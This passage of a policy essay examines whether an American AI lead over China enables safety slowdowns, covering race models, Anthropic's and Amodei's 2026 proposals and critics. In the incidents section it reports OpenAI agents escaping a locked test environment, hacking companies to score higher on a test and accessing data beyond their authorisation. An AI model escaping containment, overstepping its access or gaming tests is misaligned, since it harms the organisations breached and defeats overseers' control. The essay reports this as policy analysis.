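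Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team does not care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. The teams are assumed to reach a Nash equilibrium, in which each picks the level of safety that serves it best given what the others are doing.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ, and a winning team's safety level is also its chance of success. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can win by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ. If the runner-up lets the leader win, its expected value is s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore gains nothing by racing as long as s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader can take precautions up to the level Δ/e without giving the runner-up a reason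 to overtake it.

This supports Amodei's argument, because the leader's caution grows in proportion to its lead. Suppose full precautions take six months, as in his example, and hostility is at its maximum. A leader that is six or 24 months ahead will take all of them. A leader three months ahead will take half, which in this model means a 50% chance of disaster, and one with no lead will take none.

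In the same formula, halving hostility improves safety as much as doubling the lead. If hostility, e, falls to 0.5, a three-month lead is enough for complete precautions. Chip controls may lengthen the lead, but they lose some of that benefit if they also make China more hostile.

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. When μ is 1, the largest possible difference in capability just offsets the disadvantage of taking complete precautions. In that case, with maximum hostility and full information, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. The blogger siliconranch similarly defends export controls in *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, arguing that the risk falls when fewer people control powerful AI.

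Armstrong and his coauthors were surprised to find that information about teams' capabilities also increases the risk. With two teams, the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 50% if neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Companies now publish test scores for every major model, so the real race is closer to the more dangerous case, in which teams know each other's capabilities.

When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risks. A weak team is less likely to win against many competitors, so adding teams can reduce the danger if capability matters enough. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, quotes this result in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* to cast doubt on the idea that a large American lead is safer. But the result concerns the number of teams rather than the size of the lead, so it does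 not support him. Ding is right that the question needs more research. The model assumes that every team understands the danger and that a leader has no better use for a spare lead than taking precautions, whereas a real company could use its lead to win customers.

### Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months

Anthropic's May 2026 paper *2028* made the lead-time argument part of a policy program. It came out while President Trump was visiting China and Congress was debating chip controls, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Anthropic estimated that the United States was ahead by "at least several months" and wanted the government to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. With that lead, a capability that American companies released in 2028 would reach China in 2029 or 2030.

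Anthropic argued that a longer lead would help with safety because, in a close race, companies feel more pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments put off regulation for fear of falling behind. This is plausible, and the formal model predicts it. But the evidence in the paper is mostly about Chinese companies being careless, which does not show that American companies become more careful when their lead grows. For example, the paper notes that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025.

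The other reason is diplomatic. Anthropic supports discussing safety with Chinese experts and thinks such talks go best when the United States has a large advantage. Amodei had argued similarly to ChinaTalk. He thought no lead could last more than about two years, so he wanted the United States to use the time to set up international rules "from a place of strength". Ding replied that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation, which could be harmful if chips turn out to be a good way to check that countries keep an agreement.

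In the paper, Anthropic also expresses a reservation about the word "race", which it says wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. It expects a continuing contest for advantage instead, though elsewhere the paper describes the competition for AI leadership as largely "a race for compute". If there is no finish line, it is harder to say when a country should use its lead for safety work, because giving up six months would leave the United States six months worse off in the continuing contest.

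Anthropic's paper does not say when to use the lead for safety. It recommends closing gaps in the chip controls, stopping distillation and promoting exports of American AI. None of these would make an American company delay anything for safety. In the paper's favorable scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028. The paper argues for building a lead, and Amodei did not call for slowing down until four months later.

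### What the argument depends on

For a lead over China to make AI safer, all of these conditions have to hold:

- The lead is longer than the delay, after allowing for error.
- China cannot wipe it out by stealing or copying American models.
- A few extra months are enough to make a real difference to safety.
- The United States has the lead when dangerous systems are about to arrive.
- China does not respond to being held back in a way that cancels the benefit.
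- American companies do not use up the lead competing with one another.

A country could suddenly lose its lead if another government stole its best models. Amodei thought it possible, but "quite challenging", to prevent such theft for two years. At the time of the interview, Anthropic's security was fairly ordinary for a technology company, and it planned to protect its models against governments only once the models became more capable. He added that a thief could run a stolen model without much difficulty but would find it much harder to use it to build the next one.

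Amodei gave no reason to think six months would be enough. If people need another ten years to learn how to control very capable AI, even the longest lead he considered possible is far too short. The argument works best if the safety problem is nearly solved, and many of the advocates who worry most about losing control do not believe it is.

A short lead does help with some dangers. Anthropic reported that the Firefox browser's developers, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. They could do this before attackers had an equally good model, and without Anthropic having to stop developing new ones. The time for such repairs may be shrinking. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, compared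 with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025.

The timing is also uncertain. Amodei conceded that the critical period might come as late as 2030 and that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years. Ding pointed out that people in AI governance have been hearing since 2017 that human-level AI is two years away. He expects AI to take a decade or more to change the balance of power, as earlier technologies such as electricity did. If he is right, much of the lead could be gone before it was needed.

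### Competition among American companies

The condition about American companies is the weakest. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's caution depends on how far ahead of the runner-up it is, and when an American company leads, the runner-up is usually another American company.

At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 on Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9. The best Chinese models scored about 145. The three American companies released these models within 23 days of each other, and the difference between Google and OpenAI was smaller than the margin of error. Epoch AI found that in 2026 an eight-point gap between open and closed models corresponded to about four months, so Google's two-point lead over OpenAI corresponded to roughly one month. If Google had stopped for six months, OpenAI would probably have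 overtaken it long before any Chinese company did. Chip controls don't change this, because Google and OpenAI would be just as close to each other even if they had a two-year lead over China.

When Schneider raised the subject, Amodei said that American companies "can all be brought under the same law", so each can know that the others are taking the same precautions. He also thought that one responsible company could pressure the rest, because regulators would notice the contrast. Chinese companies are different, because Congress can give orders to OpenAI but not to DeepSeek.

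But the argument then depends on Congress passing such a law. Opponents will say the law would let China jump ahead, and Amodei has conceded that this is true when the two countries are level. He did not say how long the US lead must be before it stops being true. Estimates of the lead range from under two months to nine months, so opponents can always pick one that makes regulation look too risky. The argument for having a lead first therefore gives Congress a reason to keep delaying the law needed to use that lead for safety.

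In September 2026, Karpf (2026) still described American AI companies as "unencumbered" and in "an outright race" for market share and investors' money. His article, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responded to *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which Amodei (2026) warned that commercial incentives could drive a "race to the bottom" and that companies had to slow the growth of capabilities. Karpf agreed about the incentives but noted that Amodei's own company was winning. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had earlier compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

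The best counterevidence is Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners in April 2026, and the public had to wait until June for Fable 5, which scaling01 rates almost as highly. So a company with strong American rivals can hold back a finished model for about two months. But it can keep building the next one in the meantime, and scaling01 presumed in July that Anthropic and OpenAI had both already finished training theirs.

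## The 2026 proposals to slow down within the American lead

Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that a country two years ahead could spend six months on safety and still be ahead. In 2026 he and many other people at American AI companies called for the slowdown to begin, although the lead was far shorter than two years. Their proposals tested the lead-time argument, because Amodei and the others had to specify how much of the lead to give up and how to use the time.

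### The summer's incidents and the employees' letter

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a locked test environment and reached the internet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the agents had hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused its model training. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had been a leading advocate of fast progress, but now said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

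Other cases came to light over the following months. Parrack lists OpenAI agents that used a German software wiki as a message board, took US Census data with access keys they had found online, and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI eventually notified more than 100 organizations of misbehavior by its agents.

A week after OpenAI's first disclosure, employees of the leading companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that it had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day, some from senior executives. The total later reached 1,386. The signatories wrote that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government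 to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without halting it.

The signatories wanted governments and companies to have the option to slow down, because each company and each country is under pressure not to do so alone, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. One signatory wrote that the tools had to exist before anyone needed them. Another thought the idea "works only if it is done internationally". OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company but expected the need to arise "at some point in the future", according to a statement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

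The employees' request does not depend on the lead-time argument, because if all the leading developers slow down together, none of them needs to be ahead first. The statement does not name China or say which country should lead.

### Amodei's three steps and the China limit

The debate intensified in September. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic working on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on September 12. By that evening, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all backed it, according to the timeline in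 Mok's *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (2026).

Amodei gave two reasons for changing course. He said AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that this had drastically sped up progress since roughly the summer. He also thought OpenAI's escaped agents could have caused a catastrophe if they had been more capable. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

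He still thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense. Models then were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from them. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. If slowing down bought "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, he wrote, work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He had given no reason in 2025 to think that extra months would help, and this argument at least partly supplied one.

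His plan begins with embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work inside an AI company as some banking supervisors work inside banks. They would have the same kind of access as employees and would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

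Under Amodei's second step, any slowdown among American companies had to be "limited by the lead" they held over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead, and he expected those projects to take the alignment risks that American companies were avoiding. Even if nothing went wrong, he wrote, the Chinese projects could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

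This turns the inequality behind the lead-time argument into a rule. It allows more delay than his 2025 example, because Americans could use up the whole lead. But estimates of the lead in 2026 ranged from under two months to nine months, and even nine months is less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei wanted.

He hoped to make up the difference by widening the lead. He asked the government to keep chips and chipmaking machines from China and to crack down on distillation, and he wanted AI companies to improve their security. He believed these measures could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". But he feared that a dangerous swarm could exist within a year. Unless the measures worked much faster than he expected, the first dangerous systems would arrive while the lead still left little time to slow down.

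The United States might be able to slow down more than its lead suggests if Chinese companies depend on American ones for their progress. *America First*, an essay on Substack, suggests that American labs could then coordinate to slow the whole frontier and still keep their lead. It calls this speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign model derives from the public capabilities of American models. Nobody yet knows how much China would slow down if the United States did.

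### The November plan and the six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei turned the proposal into an outline for legislation. The law would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit on AI that improves AI and provide for pacing the frontier as a whole. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build the technology first.

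Amodei wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed, and he wanted companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with both positions. He also agreed with Amodei's brief reply to the objection about China, that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to afford reasonable precautions. Those other ways included three chip bills that Amodei backed (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security). In 2025 Amodei had talked about building a lead that the country could use later, and he was now saying that it could start using the lead it had.

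The speed limit, the most concrete part of the plan, would require a company that finishes a much stronger model to wait before using it to help build the next one. Amodei suggested a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes both of Anthropic's measures.

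Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared the September proposal to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 50 kilometers an hour instead of 90. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he decided that 85 would have been a better figure than 50. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that reaching the critical level would take six more generations of models. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, which is close to the extra time Amodei asked for and longer than any estimate of the lead over China. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait. Still, a law with the longer wait might exceed Amodei's own limit unless China slowed down too.

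In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) responds to the plan on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. The group's median estimate is that Anthropic's six-week training delay would make dangerous capabilities arrive two to three days later, less than a tenth of the length of the delay. One would expect a small effect when only one company delays one training run. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research in the meantime, and the delay did not slow its competitors.

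The estimate of two or three days comes from a model of the future, so the exact figure is unreliable, but it gives a rough sense of scale. Even if the American lead were only a month and a half, a three-day delay would use up about 7% of it. Anthropic's voluntary measures would therefore barely reduce the lead and would add almost no time for safety work. Using much of the lead for safety depended on the law, which Congress had not yet passed.

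### A gift to China, or to Anthropic

President Trump responded to the September essay by writing on social media that whoever wins AI, wins. Leavy (2026) agreed with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, an article for the British site UnHerd. Leavy thought a country could win either by reaching superintelligence first or by making the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, and that Amodei's plan threatened both.

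He argued that China was already ahead in open-weight models. People had downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months, and developing countries were coming to rely on Chinese AI. Amodei wanted developers to be able to withdraw a model if something went wrong, which is impossible once they have published its weights. This is a real drawback of the plan, but it comes from the rules on releasing models and would remain even if American companies trained new ones as fast as ever.

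Leavy's claim about superintelligence is harder to reconcile with the essay's limit, since Amodei would not let American companies slow down enough to fall behind. The critics' better point is that nobody can measure the lead accurately enough to know how much the companies could slow down without losing it.

In November, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's proposed law "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that a leading company was shaping the rules to suit itself. People with very different politics shared the suspicion. Karpf asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to go public and telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. Amodei's legislation partly answers Karpf, because the government would enforce it, but it does little to satisfy Sacks, who objected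 to the law itself.

### Objections to the China limit

Other critics wanted more caution and thought Amodei's treatment of China undermined it. In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) accepted that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but complained that Amodei never explained what it means to lead. One country may have the best model for mathematics while the other has more robots and uses AI in more factories. Bauschard argued that a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other. It would be serious if China could attack American infrastructure with AI and the United States could not detect or repair the damage, whereas a slightly higher score on a general test would not be.

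His complaint raises a practical problem for the limit, because whoever applies it has to measure the lead in months, and the number depends on which abilities they measure. Under Amodei's rule, using one of the two indexes that disagreed about Kimi K3 instead of the other would have more than tripled the time available for safety.

Bauschard also found a contradiction. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but when he discusses China he treats the same systems as weapons that obey a government. The criticism is not entirely fair, because Amodei says that Chinese projects might fail at alignment too. But if a Chinese company might lose control of its system, China's leaders have their own reason to want a slowdown, and the essay gives this little weight.

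Alex Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, welcomed the embedded evaluators but attacked the rest of Amodei's essay as a call for an AI cold war. He saw no evidence for the suggestion that people in China do not care about losing control of AI. He also disputed the claim that American companies were "carefully preventing" such risks, since OpenAI had just admitted to six more cases of worrying behavior. Amodei's reasons for writing the essay support Shultz on this point, because the incident that alarmed him happened at an American company and he acknowledged similar, less severe ones at Anthropic.

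Shultz noted that Amodei, in a CBS News interview, went only as far as saying that the two countries could probably agree to ban using AI to make bioterrorism weapons. Shultz thought this far too little to expect from the country whose cooperation the United States needs most. On distillation, he argued that Amodei was presenting a commercial problem as a national security threat.

Chinese state media made similar criticisms. The Global Times, a state newspaper, counted 12 mentions of China in the essay, according to *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), an article in the Russian state outlet Sputnik International. It quoted Xiang Ligang, a telecom commentator, who called the essay contradictory because Amodei said global pacing would need China's cooperation but also proposed to hold China back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei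 was protecting Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open-weight models.

These outlets serve governments that would benefit from weaker American controls, so their indignation is poor evidence of what Chinese officials privately think. Xiang's objection is still a good one. Since 2025, Amodei has answered that China will negotiate more seriously with a country that is well ahead. That may be true, but the United States would then be asking China to accept a slowdown that kept China behind.

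### Compute as the real lead

Avi Parrack argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organization Forethought, that Amodei's limit looks very different if the American lead consists mainly of compute. He defines pacing as doing frontier research and development below its maximum speed, for instance by capping the computing power that companies devote to it, while still letting them sell and use AI as widely as they like. He assumes that pacing is good for safety and asks whether it would harm national security.

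He thinks pacing might not slow the United States at all. OpenAI had lost weeks to months through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of those setbacks. Pacing would also give American labs time to protect themselves against spies.

His main argument starts from the ninefold American advantage in compute. The gap between individual labs is smaller, with one leading American lab having about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. Since AI can now do research, a lab with more chips can run more AI researchers as well as more experiments. But the work can't be divided up perfectly, so if the two labs' models are equally good, the American lab might do research only about 1.9 times as fast.

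The 1.9 figure is close to the square root of 3.5. If the same square-root rule holds for smaller amounts, the American lab could cut its research a great deal before losing ground.

| American lab's research compute, relative to the Chinese lab's | Share of its full research compute | Its research speed, relative to the Chinese lab's |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 100% | 1.9 times |
| 2 times | 57% | 1.4 times |
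| Equal | 29% | Equal |

By Parrack's figures, the American lab could slow to about 53% of its full speed and still match the Chinese lab, so it could keep its lead indefinitely. He suggests that the United States could also set its research spending at twice China's, let its lead grow, and put the remaining compute into safety and security. The lead-time argument, by contrast, assumes that the two countries would advance equally fast without a slowdown, so any slowdown uses up the lead.

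Compute also determines how much AI a country can use. If the two countries' models were equally good, Parrack argues, the United States could still run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces. Suppose China has one unit of compute and puts half of it into research. If the United States has nine units and matches that research, it has 8.5 left against China's 0.5, or 17 times as much. (If three American labs each matched it separately, the figure would be 15.)

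Parrack considers three objections, one of which is that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. By his numbers, a lab with all of China's chips would have more compute than the leading American lab if the leading Chinese lab now holds less than 29% of China's compute. The United States would keep its ninefold advantage only if American companies could also pool their compute, or at least divide up the work. Amodei's second step faces the same legal difficulty.

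Another objection is that export controls might fail during a US slowdown. The ninefold ratio would then shrink, and a lab that had cut its research to match China's would have to speed up again. Smuggled and rented chips already make up a large part of China's supply, so the controls could easily fail. They would probably fail gradually, though, so a government that tracked Chinese compute would have some warning.

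He also considers whether the United States could lose its lead by accident. His argument about deployment implies that it would have some protection, because a country with many more AI workers can defend itself even if its rival's best model is slightly better. But a larger workforce helps less if one model can do something decisive that no number of weaker models can stop.

The record so far gives another reason for doubt. If American research were already 1.9 times as fast as Chinese research, the lead would grow by almost 11 months each year. Instead, Chinese models have stayed roughly half a year behind since 2023, even though the United States has had much more compute throughout. Chinese labs may have kept up by copying, and Parrack expects compute to matter more as AI takes over more of the research. His speed advantage is therefore a forecast about automated research, which is what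 alarmed Amodei. A slowdown that only matches China's speed would also let China set the American pace, so if Chinese labs automated their research recklessly, American labs would have to keep up with them.

### The plan for a verified slowdown

In July the AI Futures Project published a plan that does not depend on an American lead. According to Axios' *First look*, the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 through a deal among all the major powers, centered on a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Several companies in several countries would advance slowly and in the open. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the plan's six authors, wanted AI companies to be transparent about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could check their work.

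The group disagrees with Amodei mostly about how much time safety requires. He thinks an extra year or two could help greatly. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years, even if AI speeds up the safety research, and that the American lead is nowhere near that long. If Lifland is right, slowing down within the lead would not give the United States enough time. Parrack's figures would not solve the problem either, since under them the United States could slow down only to China's pace.

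Lifland would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. This fallback is close to Amodei's main plan, but Lifland would turn to it only after finding out whether an agreement is possible. Amodei assumes from the start that Americans must stay ahead, and seeks an agreement later.

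The risk in Lifland's order is that the pause uses up the lead while diplomats talk. With a lead of about six months, negotiators would have about that long before China caught up, unless China slowed as well. A deal would also have lasting drawbacks, because it would give up the American technological lead and inspections could reveal commercial or military secrets. Kokotajlo and his coauthors knew that Congress was gridlocked and relations with China were tense, but Kokotajlo thought it was still worth recommending "what would actually be good".

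### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The American and Chinese governments did talk about AI in 2026, with modest results. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to resume official dialogue on governing AI after they met in May, but did not discuss chip controls. Soon afterward, CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* reported that China had announced the dialogue without giving a date, and that the United States had made no similar statement.

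By July officials were planning US-China talks on AI for September, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, expected the negotiators to try to agree on basic terms such as the definition of a frontier model (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). Agreeing on a definition would fall far short of agreeing to limit frontier models, but negotiators could hardly set limits without one.

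Trump and Xi met again in Washington in late September. The White House said they had agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the governments would also speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) called the summit "short on breakthroughs". Xi said that AI must develop under human control. Beijing did not immediately comment on the White House's account.

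Amodei welcomed the channel in a footnote to his November essay but insisted that the United States keep its export controls. The channel could help in an emergency. For example, if a swarm of agents escaped from an American lab and attacked Chinese computers, officials could explain that it was an accident before China retaliated. But a channel for reporting incidents does not limit how fast either country develops AI or let either one check what the other is building.

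## The argument that democracies must lead

Amodei would let American companies slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, because he thinks it matters who builds powerful AI first as well as how carefully they build it. He argues that very capable AI brings military advantage and lets a government repress people without needing other people to do it. He thinks the Chinese government would use it in both ways, and that whoever gets ahead early may stay ahead.

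### Amodei's two worlds

In his essay on DeepSeek, Amodei called the AI systems he expected "countries of geniuses in a datacenter". If both the United States and China had them, he thought, science and technology would advance extremely fast in both countries. But even if the two countries had equally good AI, he thought China could put more of its talent and money into military uses. Together with its large industrial base, this could give China a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything".

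In the unipolar world, only the United States and its allies have such systems, and they might take the commanding lead instead. Amodei raised the possibility that they would also keep it, because AI can help to build smarter AI. He added in a footnote that he wanted to stop China from gaining military dominance, not to deny it the benefits of AI in science and medicine.

One side ends up dominating the other in both worlds. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* objected that this was a choice between an American dystopia and a Chinese one. It noted that OpenAI was already working with the weapons company Anduril, and suggested starting by keeping American companies from militarizing AI.

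China has since gained access to millions of chips, the threshold Amodei set, but its best models still trail American ones, so his forecast of what would happen if China caught up remains untested.

### OpenAI's use of the same language

In March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House proposals for a national AI Action Plan. Christopher Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, wrote in the cover letter that American AI "built on democratic principles" had to prevail over authoritarian AI built by the Chinese Communist Party. He took DeepSeek's R1 as evidence that the American lead was narrow and shrinking, whereas Amodei thought people had greatly overstated the threat to that lead. Lehane also warned that Beijing could force DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm.

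Lehane used this mainly to argue for fewer rules. He counted 781 AI bills in American states that year and said such laws helped China, because states could enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. He proposed that companies work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". In return, they would be shielded from state rules on the security of frontier models. He gave the example of SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024. He also wanted the law to let American companies train on copyrighted material, since Chinese companies would do so anyway.

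On export controls, OpenAI wanted to keep the three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule but move more countries into the top one. Countries could qualify by committing to use AI in line with democratic principles that the US government would set out.

Amodei and Lehane argued for different policies from the same premise, which gives no reason to prefer Amodei's. If the main danger is that China gets ahead, any rule that slows an American company is suspect, including a safety rule. An advocate can avoid that conclusion only by adding that American systems are dangerous too, which Amodei's essay on DeepSeek did not say.

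OpenAI's list of democratic principles included preventing governments from using AI "to amass power and control their citizens". That principle applies to Washington as much as to Beijing, and a year later it became the subject of a lawsuit.

### From a better model to military power

Anthropic's *2028* gives the most detailed account of how a lead in AI would become a military one. The Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic argues that when a new model is better at choosing targets or finding software flaws, the government that controls it can field it "in weeks, not years". It also expects AI to speed up research in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, which would extend the lead to other military technology.

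The claim is most convincing for hacking. Anthropic's Mythos Preview can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help, and an attack using such a model needs very little besides computing power. If a Chinese lab had built one first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone patched the flaws.

A better model can improve an army's existing drones, perhaps within weeks, but it does not supply the drones. Bauschard says a country also needs minerals, components, energy, factories, trained engineers, organized military units and a way to move them to the fighting. These take years to build up. Amodei's bipolar world depends on the same point, since he expects China to win if the two countries have equal AI, partly because of its industry. If he is right, the United States needs AI that is better than China's by enough to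 make up for having fewer factories, and he does not estimate how much better.

Anthropic partly accepts this. It divides the competition into four fronts: the intelligence of the models, their adoption at home, their distribution around the world, and political stability during the economic upheaval. It considers intelligence the most important, but concedes that China could make up for slightly weaker models by building them into its economy and security services faster and selling them cheaply abroad. So even by Anthropic's account, the lead of 12 to 24 months in model capability that it is aiming for would not settle the contest.

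One way around the problem is to suppose that AI will be capable enough to solve the industrial problems too. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* compares such expectations to religious prophecy and observes that if AGI can solve every other scientific problem, building it becomes the only scientific problem that matters. An advocate who reasons this way no longer needs to consider industrial capacity, but has to imagine a system far more powerful than anything people have learned to control.

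### Repression, and how long a lead would last

Dictators have always needed police, informers and soldiers, some of whom may refuse orders. Anthropic argues that powerful AI could remove this limit by automating their work. As evidence that the Chinese government would use AI this way, it cites Xinjiang, where security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to control ethnic minorities. China has also sold such technology to other autocratic governments. This is the best-supported step in the argument, since it extrapolates from what the government already does.

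It is less clear how an American lead would prevent the Chinese government from automating its policing. To watch its own population, a government needs only a good enough model, not the best in the world, and enough chips to run it. The lead that Anthropic wants would delay China's automated police by a year or two. A shortage of chips would limit the scale of surveillance for longer. An American lead might do more good in other countries, if it led them to buy American systems instead of Chinese ones.

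Repression at home is also a poor guide to how a country treats others. In the comments on a Max Tegmark essay on the LessWrong forum, one commenter argued that a government answerable to its voters would probably share the benefits of AGI widely, but was not confident that the United States would remain a true democracy. Another replied that people living far from both countries are more likely to experience American bombs than Chinese ones.

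The last step, that an early lead would last, has little support so far, because the gap between American and Chinese models has stayed small. Anthropic expects this to change, arguing that more computing power leads to better algorithms and that AI will increasingly do the research itself, so an advantage compounds. That could happen, but the same process led Amodei to conclude in September 2026 that companies had to slow down, because capabilities might outrun the work of controlling them. The leader would therefore be most likely to lose control of its own systems under the same conditions that made its lead most durable.

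### Tegmark's suicide race

Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and the president of the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. In October 2024 he attacked Amodei's entente strategy in *The Hopium Wars*. He argued that racing to build AGI would be against American interests, even if American power were all that mattered, because the United States would not control the AGI it built.

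He distinguished an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes. He expected that if the West scaled up quickly, China would do the same and both would cut corners. He thought people were much closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. In his view, current methods train models not to say bad things, which is different from training them not to want bad things. He compared this to teaching a committed Nazi never to reveal his opinions.

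Tegmark noted that Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree that smarter-than-human AI could take over. They disagree with him only in expecting to keep it under control. Amodei later wrote in a January 2026 essay that a country of geniuses in a datacenter would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to, as Fortune (2026) reported.

Tegmark's alternative was to develop AI that people can control, which he called "tool AI", as fast as possible, and to forbid AGI until its makers could show it was safe. He wanted numerical safety limits like those for jet engines, whose chance of failing must be below 0.0001% per hour. He did not think a treaty had to come first. He expected the US government and the Chinese Communist Party to each restrict their own companies and then cooperate, because neither would want a company to build something that could overthrow it.

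### Replies to Tegmark

Commenters on the essay raised several objections, the best of which concerned Tegmark's game theory. One commenter pointed out that if China is going to build AGI regardless, racing can make sense even when the risk of an AI takeover is high. A simple calculation shows when it does.

Suppose AGI under American control and a world without AGI are each worth 1, AGI under Chinese control is worth v, and an AI takeover is worth 0. Whoever builds AGI loses control of it with probability p, and if the United States abstains, China builds it with probability q. Building first is worth 1 − p to the United States, and abstaining is worth (1 − q) + q(1 − p)v. Building first is therefore better if q > p / (1 − v(1 − p)). The table gives this threshold for nine cases.

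| Chance of losing control (p) | Chinese control as bad as a takeover (v = 0) | Half as good as American control (v = 0.5) | Nearly as good (v = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
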